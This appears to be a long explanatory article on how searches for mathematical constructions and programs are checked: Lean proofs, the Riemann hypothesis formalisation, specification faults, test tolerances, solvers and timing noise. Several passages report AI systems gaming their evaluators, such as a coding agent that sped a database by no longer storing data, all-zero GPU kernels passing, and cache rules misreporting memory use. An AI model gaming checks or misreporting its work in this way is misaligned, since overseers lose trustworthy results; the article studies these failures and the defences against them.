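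A check can also be exact but test the wrong statement. In a variant of the autocorrelation problem where *f* may be negative, the inequality concerns the largest absolute value of the autoconvolution. AlphaEvolve's evaluator took the maximum before the absolute value, so it ignored large negative values. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) found that, under the inequality as stated, the published function scores much worse than the reported 1.4557. Georgiev and colleagues list the two versions as separate problems, with bounds of 1.4688 and 1.4557.

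Other failures come from scores that give the search too little direction. One problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch one another. The natural score, the number of touching pairs, doesn't change as two cylinders move closer together until they meet. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the team instead added up the squared differences between each pair's axis distance and 2. AlphaEvolve got this total down to about 10<sup>-23</sup> in two hours.

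When the search tried to arrange eight cylinders so that each touched all the others, its error never fell below 0.003. This suggests that no such arrangement exists. Counting the equations also suggests this, because seven cylinders have 22 degrees of freedom and 21 conditions to meet, while eight have 26 degrees of freedom and 28 conditions. Neither observation proves it. AlphaEvolve also failed to find counterexamples to several conjectures, but those conjectures may be true or the counterexamples may just be hard to find.

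The sequence problem in the table is a clearer failure, because a sequence of length 1,160 is known to exist. AlphaEvolve reached a length of about 200 on its own and 380 with a hint. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

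### Had anyone tried hard before?

That conclusion is close to a common objection, that many of these records were broken because few people had ever applied serious computing power to the problems. A second autocorrelation problem provides good evidence for the objection. AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962, but *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality* (2025) reported a better value, about 0.9016, found with ordinary gradient methods six months before AlphaEvolve's result appeared. AlphaEvolve reached 0.961 only after its team saw this result and ran the system for longer.

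Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested the objection more directly in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). They spent $20 on each of nine AlphaEvolve problems. Their better baseline shows a language model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, regardless of score, and keeps the best result at the end. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine. On the uncertainty-principle problem, every method improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. Mathematicians had already found stronger bounds by other means.

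Results on heavily studied problems fit the same pattern. AlphaEvolve matched about 60 of the best known maximum-volume polyhedra but improved none of them. It also beat no records for placing points in a square so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

The objection doesn't explain every result, though. The kissing number record in dimension 11 had stood at 582 for about 40 years before mathematicians raised it to 592, and the baselines of Gideoni and colleagues reached only 438. The researchers who held the previous record on the 64 × 64 grid had suspected that 112 points were possible and spent many months looking for such a set. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, with some advice about its likely shape.

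The objection that people had made little effort on these problems before doesn't affect whether the results are correct, since a valid packing proves its bound regardless. It mainly affects what we can infer about the search from the records. The simple baselines got as far as they did with almost no search strategy, but they still needed the evaluator to pick out the best program. Much of AlphaEvolve's advantage may be that each new problem takes little work. For a problem about routing traffic around a ring-shaped network, it raised a lower bound from 1.1 to 1.119. Georgiev and colleagues believe that a clever program written by a person would eventually have found the same construction, but their own effort with AlphaEvolve took hours instead of weeks.

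## What changes when a proof checker does the scoring?

A packing or a cap set proves its bound because a program can check the whole object. Tests can cover only some cases of a claim about every prime number, or about every input a program might receive. But such a claim may have a finite proof that a program can check instead. With a proof checker such as Lean as the evaluator, a search can work on general claims and still get an exact verdict.

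### How Lean checks a proof

Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. This theorem states that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9:

```
theorem sum_odds (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

Here `n : ℕ` means that *n* can be any natural number, and `Finset.range n` contains the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles the file with a warning, so people can fix the goal before anyone has a proof. A prover, meaning a program or model that writes proofs, then has to replace `sorry` with something like this:

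```
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

This is a proof by induction. The `zero` line covers *n* = 0, where both sides are 0. The `succ` line assumes the claim for *n*, named `ih`, and proves it for *n* + 1. It splits off the last term of the sum and uses `ih` to replace the rest with *n*². That leaves *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)², which `ring` confirms by algebra.

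Commands such as `simp` and `ring` are *tactics*, small programs that construct the detailed proof. Nobody has to trust them, because Lean's trusted core checks every step they produce against fixed rules of logic. The core would reject a faulty step whether it came from a bug in `ring` or from a language model that wrote the whole proof.

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, and Sutherland confirmed that the Riemann hypothesis proof depends on no others. But anyone can add an axiom to a file, which makes cheating easy. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that if a file already contains the target as an axiom, a prover can "prove" it just by citing it. Lean also treats `sorry` as a special axiom. A single command lists all the axioms behind a theorem, so an evaluator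 can detect both added axioms and `sorry`.

The short proof above covers every *n*, whereas a test of the first million values would leave the rest unproven. For the Riemann hypothesis, the finite check that theHigherGeometer describes took 240 million lines of Lean, about 14 times as many as the first published proof of the full hypothesis.

When a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement is proven, provided that the checker has no relevant bug. A rejection shows only that this proof fails, so the statement may still be true.

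### How provers find out that they are getting closer

If someone deletes `ih` from the last line of the example, the proof fails, just as a page of nonsense would. A search that receives only the verdict has no information showing that the broken proof was one word away from success.

Lean's error messages contain more information than the verdict. Without `ih`, `ring` can't finish, and Lean prints the equation left to prove and the available assumptions. A language model can often work out the repair from these. *QEDIA* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general approach of theorem-proving agents, which write a candidate proof, read the diagnostics and revise.

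A prover can also break a theorem into smaller lemmas, put `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof, and check that the lemmas together imply the theorem. It can then check the proof of each lemma separately. But the number of unproved lemmas can be a poor guide to how much work remains. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) used AI agents to formalise his own claimed proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. Lean accepted each reduction, but writing out the last step exposed a claim that the whole argument depended on and the manuscript had never proved.

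AlphaProof was part of Google DeepMind's silver-medal performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and, according to the Lean project's timeline, *Nature* published the work in November 2025. AlphaProof built proofs one tactic at a time, and Lean returned the remaining goals after each. A neural network proposed tactics and estimated how promising each unfinished proof was, and it learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. For the hardest problems, the system also practised on many variants, some of them easier, so that it had successes to learn from.

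Libraries help in a different way, by shortening the proof that a prover has to write. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, any of which a new proof can cite. The example above cites `Finset.sum_range_succ`. Without that lemma, a prover would first have to prove that a sum can be split at its last term.

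### Searching for quantum programs

Quantum algorithms are a natural use for a proof checker because nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to run the most useful ones, and ordinary computers can simulate only small or special cases. In the Google study *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues therefore had teams of Gemini 4 agents write quantum programs together with Lean proofs that the programs were correct and stayed within a stated resource limit.

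For each problem, the researchers wrote a *specification*, a Lean file that stated precisely what a correct solution must do and marked the gaps to fill with `sorry`. In one problem from nuclear fusion, the agents had to fill in the number of extra working qubits, the circuit, its claimed resource use, and proofs of correctness and resource use. For most of the problems, the researchers measured resource use as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, operations that are resource-intensive on error-corrected quantum computers.

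This set-up produces a graded score from a pass/fail checker by ranking valid programs according to their proved cost. However, unfinished proofs earn no credit. The set-up also moves much of the work from the evaluator to the search, which must supply a proof with every candidate.

The agents could edit any file in their workspace, so they could have made a task easier by weakening the theorem or changing a definition. The researchers guarded against this by freezing each specification and running a separate verifier outside the agents' environment. The verifier used Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, to check each submission in a clean sandbox. A submission passed only if:

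- the target theorems and every definition they depend on matched the frozen specification;
- the proofs used only the three standard axioms, and no `sorry`;
- the proved cost worked out to the figure claimed.

Four of the five problems used the cost measure above:

| Problem | Cost before | Cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing arcsin for 25-bit numbers | over 1.08 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 3.70 × 10<sup>5</sup> | over 290× |
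| How fusion fuel slows an alpha particle (stopping power) | 5.42 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4.59 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 11.8× |
| Light-driven reaction of a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6.06 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 8.22× |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 4.37 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2.49× |

The fifth problem was searching a list with several queries at once, and the best new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries.

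The factor of 290 for arcsin partly reflects its baseline, a 2018 method that was less accurate than the specification required. The factor of 2.49 for the enzyme is a stricter comparison. The published method had a cost of 2.26 × 10<sup>12</sup>, but Shirobokov and colleagues added later improvements to it before making the comparison.

Arcsin is also the one problem where the team could use both kinds of evaluator. If a circuit uses only a restricted set of gates, an ordinary computer can test it by simulation in seconds. The agents first searched among these circuits and cut the cost from over 1.08 × 10<sup>8</sup> to 4.15 × 10<sup>5</sup>, a factor of about 260. The researchers then allowed a wider set of gates and switched to proofs. The agents found a way to look up coefficients with 33% fewer gates, which lowered the total cost by 11%, to 3.70 × 10<sup>5</sup>.

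The fast simulator accounted for nearly all of the gain, which suggests using a fast test wherever one exists and saving proofs for designs that test can't evaluate. The result doesn't show that simulation is the better evaluator in general, because the simulator ran first and the proof stage started from a design that was already well optimised.

The other problems had no such test. The fusion program has to simulate an alpha particle and 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons, with a small error for every physically allowed state of the electrons. The agents' main idea was to move the electrons onto a grid in ordinary space, where the circuit can use the rule that at most two electrons share a point. This cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates. Together with a 23% saving in qubits, that accounts for the 11.8-fold reduction.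 The shortcut is valid only if it works for every allowed state, and establishing that takes a proof because tests cover only a sample of states.

Proofs also let the teams reuse one another's work without reviewing it. A shared wiki stored verified programs, useful lemmas and notes on dead ends, and one note proving that a shortcut could not work stopped two proposals from other teams. The agents met every four hours in online "conferences" to discuss unproved ideas. Shirobokov and colleagues attribute an average of 39% of the cost reduction across the three scientific problems to ideas that passed from one team to another.

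The verifier caught broken proofs but not mistakes in the specification. Some candidates scored better without improving the circuit because of a flaw in how a specification counted one type of gate, and the specification had to be changed. A specification can also be too strict. The one for the 47-atom molecule required the program to be correct even on physically impossible states, which ruled out the kind of shortcut that had worked for fusion.

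### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files, written with Claude. There was no paper for a referee to read. Fukui recounts that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous unreadable document.

Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in only two lines. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is not one of the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Mathlib's definition also excludes *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no value, because a function in Lean has to return something for every input. A reader needs to know details like this to judge whether the definition is right.

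Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, had set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through them for Alpöge's proof:

1. *Is the formal statement correct?* Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
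3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's own core accepted it, as did several independent checkers. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Only the first question called for mathematical judgement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported the formal statement the year before, so nobody could have tailored it to fit the proof. Running software answered the other three questions. One of the two verified checkers, written by Breitner, processed the whole export in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

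Five days after the release, a rewrite appeared with 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code. It proved the same theorems, so nobody had to review their statements again. Independent checks of the new proof finished the next day.

One early objection illustrates the division between statement and proof. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) discusses a manuscript in which J. L. Nielsen called the proof invalid because some of the geometric conditions in the archive are always true. Such a condition can make a lemma less informative than its name suggests, but it can't make the final theorem false, because the theorem's statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the checkers verified every step of its proof.

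Understanding the proof is taking much longer than checking it, and most mathematicians can't yet explain why the theorem is true. Fukui describes a 265-page guide for human readers that reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but doesn't prove them.

### Does the formal statement match the intention?

Few statements have been formalized as carefully as the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard's post gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup> for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless for a search, because a false statement has no valid proof and the search fails. A statement that is easier than intended is more dangerous, because the search can succeed and report a result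 that nobody wanted.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their automatic checks covered 13 versions of these collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and produced 4,833 findings. These are mostly warnings, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so the total is not an error rate. But 398 findings came with a machine-checked certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample.

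One problem was about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. Its Lean version required that no smaller number be a period but did not exclude 0, which always counts as one. No sequence could meet the conditions, and anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the theorem had a trivial proof. Other faults came from Lean's arithmetic, where 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 is also 0. Using corrected problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such faults had made some provers' scores too high and others too low.

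For recent research, the formal statement may also cover less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and according to Buzzard's post, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with checked code could easily assume so.

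The sharpest criticism concerns a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. It showed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the accompanying Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve.

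Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lean-QuantumAlg* that a different proof of the same statement still establishes the statement but doesn't validate the original argument. So the formal Navier–Stokes theorem still holds despite the criticism, but Lean no longer supports the written proof. The impossibility result rules out a perfect automatic translator for all mathematical writing, but it doesn't stop an expert from checking one particular statement. That check is all a search needs when people wrote its specification in advance.

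Researchers are trying to automate part of this check. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) tests a formal statement by comparing its logical consequences with those of the original. Using this test during translation led to 47% fewer statements that drifted from the intended meaning. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, matched formal and informal statements phrase by phrase in 460 examples and found that the meaning of a phrase often depends on context that is hard to recover. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) splits a written proof into segments so that each can correspond to a formal step.

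These tools can't yet replace human reviewers, and the amount of Lean code is growing quickly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that a hasty effort would probably do lasting damage. Definitions are the main risk, because a wrong definition in a shared library changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it. An AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard's post about it doesn't mention anyone who claims to have checked them all. He argues that the best evidence for the definitions is the proof itself, presumably because a mistake in one of them would probably make the theorem false.

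Zhang and colleagues try to limit how much of the code people must read. Their framework separates the problem from the program that solves it, and ties the program's correctness and resource use to the same run. Otherwise an AI agent could "prove" that a circuit uses three gates by proving that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, which is true whatever the circuit. For a quantum attack on the RSA-2048 encryption standard, a reviewer has to read about 830 of 193,000 lines if they trust the framework, or about 4,400 if they trust only Lean and Mathlib. These line counts can understate the work, because an expert can take longer to judge one line of a definition than a page of ordinary code.

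## How can a machine-found program be shown to be correct?

Few searches demand a proof with every candidate, as Shirobokov and colleagues did for quantum programs. Most run each program on some inputs and check the results. Between a handful of tests and a full proof there are several other methods:

| Method | What a pass guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | correct on the chosen inputs | writing the expected answers |
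| Randomised and adversarial tests | errors are probably rare among inputs like those generated | a trusted reference or a property to check |
| Exhaustive tests | correct on every input in a small domain | doubles with each extra bit of input |
| Equivalence checking with a logic solver | same output as a trusted program on every input | solving time, which can explode |
| Full proof | meets the specification on every input, under stated assumptions | writing the specification and the proof |

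Suppose the goal is a function that finds the midpoint of two whole numbers, rounded down, and the search proposes `(a + b) / 2`. The formula is mathematically correct, but a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and drops whatever doesn't fit. With 8 bits the largest number is 255, so 200 + 100 becomes 44 and the function returns 22 instead of 150.

### Tests on chosen and random inputs

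A unit test checks whether a program returns the expected answer for one input, such as 3 for the midpoint of 2 and 4. The faulty midpoint function passes any number of these tests if they all use small numbers. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that no finite set of tests can distinguish correct code from code that is merely plausible.

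In practice, many programs that pass their tests are still wrong. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes for reported problems in real Python projects, and about a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input. Tests can also omit a requirement. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by making it stop storing the data, and the new version passed its tests.

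Randomised tests don't need hand-written answers because they compare the candidate's output with that of a slow but trusted program, or check a property that every correct output must have. A test that draws numbers evenly from the whole 64-bit range exposes the faulty midpoint almost at once, because about half of all pairs overflow, but a test that draws only numbers below a million never exposes it. Adversarial tests use inputs that are likely to cause failures, such as the largest possible values.

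If a program passes *N* independent random tests, we can be roughly 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in *N* inputs drawn the same way. But a program that fails on only one pair of 64-bit numbers will almost always pass 100,000 such tests.

Many properties apply only to inputs that meet some condition, which makes random testing harder. Only about one in 3.6 million random orderings of ten different numbers is sorted, so if a random test of a function that requires sorted lists used such orderings, nearly all the lists it tried would be unsorted. Mittelman, Goldstein and Lampropoulos (2026), in *Testing Theorems, Fully Automatically*, built a tool that automatically works out how to generate suitable inputs. The tool was as good at finding bugs as tests that experts had written by hand, and sometimes better. They use it on theorems, because a quick test can reveal that a statement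 is false before anyone works for hours to prove it.

### How a loose tolerance breaks a test

Numerical code is also hard to check because a correct program's output rarely matches the reference exactly. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so the test has to allow some error. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for GPU kernels, allows an error of about 10<sup>-4</sup> per entry for 32-bit numbers and 10<sup>-2</sup> for 16-bit ones.

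Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that this makes the test for softmax worthless. Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The rows in this problem have 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 2.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> and the largest is about 4 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. An output of all zeros is never wrong by more than about 4 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, so it passes at both tolerances. All-zero outputs pass on four of the 60 problems they examined at the 16-bit tolerance, and on two at the 32-bit tolerance.

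Two wrong GPU kernels passed in the researchers' own experiments, which used the 16-bit tolerance. One applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 entries, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its entries were nearly 400 times too large, but they passed because they were still only about 0.001. The researchers treated this kernel as their best result for two days. The 32-bit tolerance would have caught it, but would still have accepted a blank output. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to run 283 times faster than the baseline. The researchers investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible.

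A better test measures the error relative to the size of the correct output. Agarwal and colleagues set the limit at 2%, so a blank output, which has an error of 100%, fails. They also check properties of the operation itself, such as whether each softmax row adds up to 1. But a stricter test can reject correct code if the test itself has a bug. An early version of their check gave the reference and the candidate different random weights, so three correct GPU kernels seemed to have errors of 140%.

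### Testing every input

If a program has few enough possible inputs, the evaluator can test it on all of them. A program that takes two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, which a computer can check in well under a second. With two 64-bit numbers, there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, too many for any computer to check.

Sometimes a theorem shows that testing a small set of inputs is enough to prove a program correct. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares the values at two positions and swaps them if the larger comes first. According to the *zero-one principle*, a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts every sequence of any values. With 16 inputs, there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones, compared with 16! ≈ 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> orderings of 16 different numbers. The best known network of that size has 60 comparators,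 so a complete check takes fewer than four million comparisons.

To see why the principle holds, suppose a network fails on some input, so that its output has a value *y* somewhere before a smaller value *z*. We replace every number in the input with 1 if it is at least *y*, and with 0 otherwise. This replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparator produces the same result whether the replacement happens before or after it. The network's new output is therefore the old output with the same replacement applied. It has a 1 where *y* was and a later 0 where *z* was, so it isn't sorted. Any network that fails on some input therefore also fails on some sequence of zeros and ones.

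Take a network with three positions that compares the first two and then the last two. It fails on 3, 2, 1, and replacing every number that is at least 2 gives a zero-one sequence that also fails:

```
3 2 1   →   2 3 1   →   2 1 3
1 1 0   →   1 1 0   →   1 0 1
```

Comparing the first two positions once more repairs it.

The proof works only because a network makes the same comparisons whatever the input. A program that returns its list unchanged if the first three numbers are all different, and otherwise sorts it correctly, would pass all 65,536 tests, because a sequence of zeros and ones never contains three different values. It would then fail on almost every real list. The tests are therefore a fast and exact evaluator for a search that evolves lists of comparators, but not a reliable one for a search that evolves ordinary sorting code.

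### Equivalence checking with a logic solver

A logic solver can check a program over a huge range of inputs without trying each one. It translates the candidate and a trusted program into logical formulas and looks for an input on which their outputs differ. For the faulty midpoint, the trusted program could do the addition with one extra bit, and the solver would return a counterexample such as 200 and 100 in the 8-bit case.

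A correct alternative is `(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)`. It adds the value of the bits that *a* and *b* share to half the value of the bits in which they differ, so no intermediate result gets too large. For 200 and 100, that gives 64 + 86 = 150. Here the solver would find that no counterexample exists, which proves the formula correct for every pair of 64-bit numbers.

A solver's running time is unpredictable, since some formulas take far longer than others of the same length. Ma and colleagues compared solver-based tools with proofs that an AI agent writes in Lean. The solver-based tools were faster, but when they ran out of time there was nothing else to try.

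No method can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs. Suppose a checker could. For any program *P*, we can write a program *A* that takes a number *n*, runs *P* for *n* steps, and returns 1 if *P* has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. Let *B* be a program that always returns 0. *A* and *B* agree on every *n* exactly when *P* never finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

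The argument relies on *n* having no upper limit. If a language allows only fixed-size inputs and rules out unbounded loops and recursion, each program has finitely many inputs and finishes on all of them. Equivalence is then decidable in principle, because a computer could run both programs on every input and compare the results. Even in an unrestricted language, where equivalence is undecidable, people can still prove that some particular pairs of programs are equivalent.

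### Restricting what the search can write

Some programs have no single correct output to compare with. A cache, for example, keeps a limited amount of data within quick reach, and its eviction rule decides what to remove when the cache is full. The rule may remove any item, and some choices lead to better performance. But it must not crash, corrupt memory or use more space than the cache has.

In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) show how easily generated rules break such requirements while scoring well. They first let Claude Opus 4.5 write cache rules with few restrictions in an evolutionary search of 50 iterations. Several rules, including the best one, reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per stored object but used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported figure, so it let these rules keep more objects than the cache could hold, which inflated their scores.

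The researchers also ran a coding agent ten times. Four of its ten rules changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. Another had a bug that the tests never triggered. It could release the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data.

They then restricted the model's code much more tightly, letting it choose only among eight objects that an existing rule had already picked for removal. This prevented the violations but also most of the gains. The best rule reduced cache misses by up to 7.76% compared with removing the oldest object first, while a standard textbook rule achieved 7.53%.

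Vulcan is a compromise in which the model writes only the function that ranks objects or computes a value, while code that people maintain keeps the statistics and carries out the decisions. The model writes this function in a small language called Anvil, which has no pointers, recursion or unbounded loops and doesn't let programs request memory. Every valid program therefore finishes and can't corrupt or leak memory, so nobody has to prove this for each candidate. Even with these restrictions, the search found cache rules with up to half as many misses as existing ones on particular workloads. The guarantee covers safe execution but not performance on other workloads, and it depends on the surrounding code being right.

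Another option is to leave the search unrestricted but require each result to come with a *certificate*, evidence of its correctness, which a simpler, trusted program can check. The compiler in *CompCert4Lean* (2026) does something similar with its register allocator, which chooses the values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. A verified program checks the allocator's output every time, so nobody has to trust the allocator itself.

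### What a full proof covers

A full proof can cover any kind of program and any property that people can state precisely. The main obstacle used to be the labour involved. For *Keel* (2026), a program that checks safety proofs inside the Linux operating system, the proofs about the running code are 14 times as long as the code. Rechecking the proofs is quick by comparison, since building the entire project takes under six minutes on a 12-core Apple processor.

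AI has greatly reduced the labour of formal verification. Coding agents moved CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The largest example is Google DeepMind's work on the encrypted messaging service Signal, which Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe. People wrote the Signal software, but the method would apply equally to a program that a search had found. One AI agent drafted the specification under human guidance, and a team of others wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs establish, among other things, that:

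- the handshake that starts a conversation stays secret;
- an attacker can't impersonate one of the participants;
- stealing today's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages;
- a conversation can become secure again after a break-in.

These results depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which include the security specifications and a description of how the processor's instructions behave. The proofs apply to the compiled program, so they don't assume that the compiler is correct. In contrast, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) verifies Rust source code, and its proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the tools that translate the code into Lean are correct.

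The verification also does not show that Signal as a whole is secure. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the agents verified a small command-line program built with Signal's library. The verification covers only conversations between two people, leaves out key generation and assumes that the underlying cryptographic operations are sound. Against a future quantum attacker, it covers only the secrecy of the handshake. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, it also excludes group chats, the phone apps and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes.

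The project took four weeks. To check that the specification could catch real mistakes, the researchers put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each violated a security theorem.

Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) describes an open-source tool that brings proofs to more ordinary code by turning existing test suites into verification tasks. Ma and colleagues used it on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software bugs. In one, a plotting library sometimes cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one. Without the second condition, a program could pass by drawing an enormous box.

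Each proof shows that an implementation satisfies its specification on every permitted input. But connecting that result to the bug report requires three assumptions:

1. *The specification captures what people wanted.* BenchProofer checks that the original buggy code fails it, and that small deliberate changes to the correct code usually fail too.
2. *The existing functions that the new code calls behave as described.* BenchProofer takes these descriptions as axioms and tests them on many inputs, but doesn't prove them.
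3. *The verified code matches the real Python code.* The proof is about a version in another language, so the tool compares the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs and has AI auditors look for differences.

Randomised tests therefore come back at the edges of the proof, and with them the risk that nobody tried the one input that matters.

When Claude Opus 4.8 received a correct formal specification, the share of problems it resolved rose from 85% to 95%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models of the code. They work for a company that sells verification, but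 the audit supports their argument.

A search can spread that work over many candidates, because people write the specification once and the checker applies it to every program. The search still needs a separate score for performance. Lorica describes lean-zip, a data compressor written in Lean, which comes with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. A program that leaves the file unchanged also has that property. The proof would let a search rewrite the compressor freely without risking data loss, but the evaluator would still have to measure how small the files become and how long the program takes.

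## How far can a measured running time be trusted as a score?

Unlike a proof checker's verdict, a program's measured running time is rarely exactly the same twice, so a search for faster code works with scores that contain errors. Because the search keeps the best of many such scores, it favours candidates whose errors made them look faster.

### Why running times vary

Some of the largest errors in measured running time come from other jobs on the same machine. In *KREX*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) replayed benchmark commands from AI agents that write GPU kernels. With eight commands sharing each GPU, the measured times were 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as when each command ran alone. In one session, the agent's best candidate took 49.0 microseconds on an otherwise idle GPU and the second-best took 50.3. On shared GPUs the two measured 53.9 and 49.3, so an agent relying on those times would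 keep the slower one. Sharing reversed six of the ten pairwise comparisons among that session's candidates. Repeating the measurement and averaging the results doesn't fix this, because interference tends to add time, which inflates the average.

Giving each program a GPU to itself solves the problem but wastes hardware. In a typical command, the timed part takes only 8.5% of the total time, and start-up and compilation take most of the rest. Feng and colleagues' system reserves the GPU for the timed part alone, which let one type of GPU process 3.4 times as many commands.

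Processors also adjust their clock speed as their temperature and power draw change. According to *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026), a GPU's clock typically varies by 5–15% between measurements made minutes or hours apart. The paper addresses this by locking the clock at a speed the GPU can sustain. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), which compares programming languages on a GPU, reports a single session in which the clock went from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. If every run of one program comes before every run of another, such a change looks like a difference between the programs, so the study alternated them.

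Early runs are often slower because caches are still empty. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) found that the time for one kind of memory read drifted by 43% over a series of tests, depending on their order. People who run benchmarks usually discard the first few runs because they assume the speed then settles. *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold* (2016) tested this assumption on small programs in languages that compile code while it runs. Depending on the machine, only 30.0–43.5% of the combinations of program and language system consistently settled at their peak speed.

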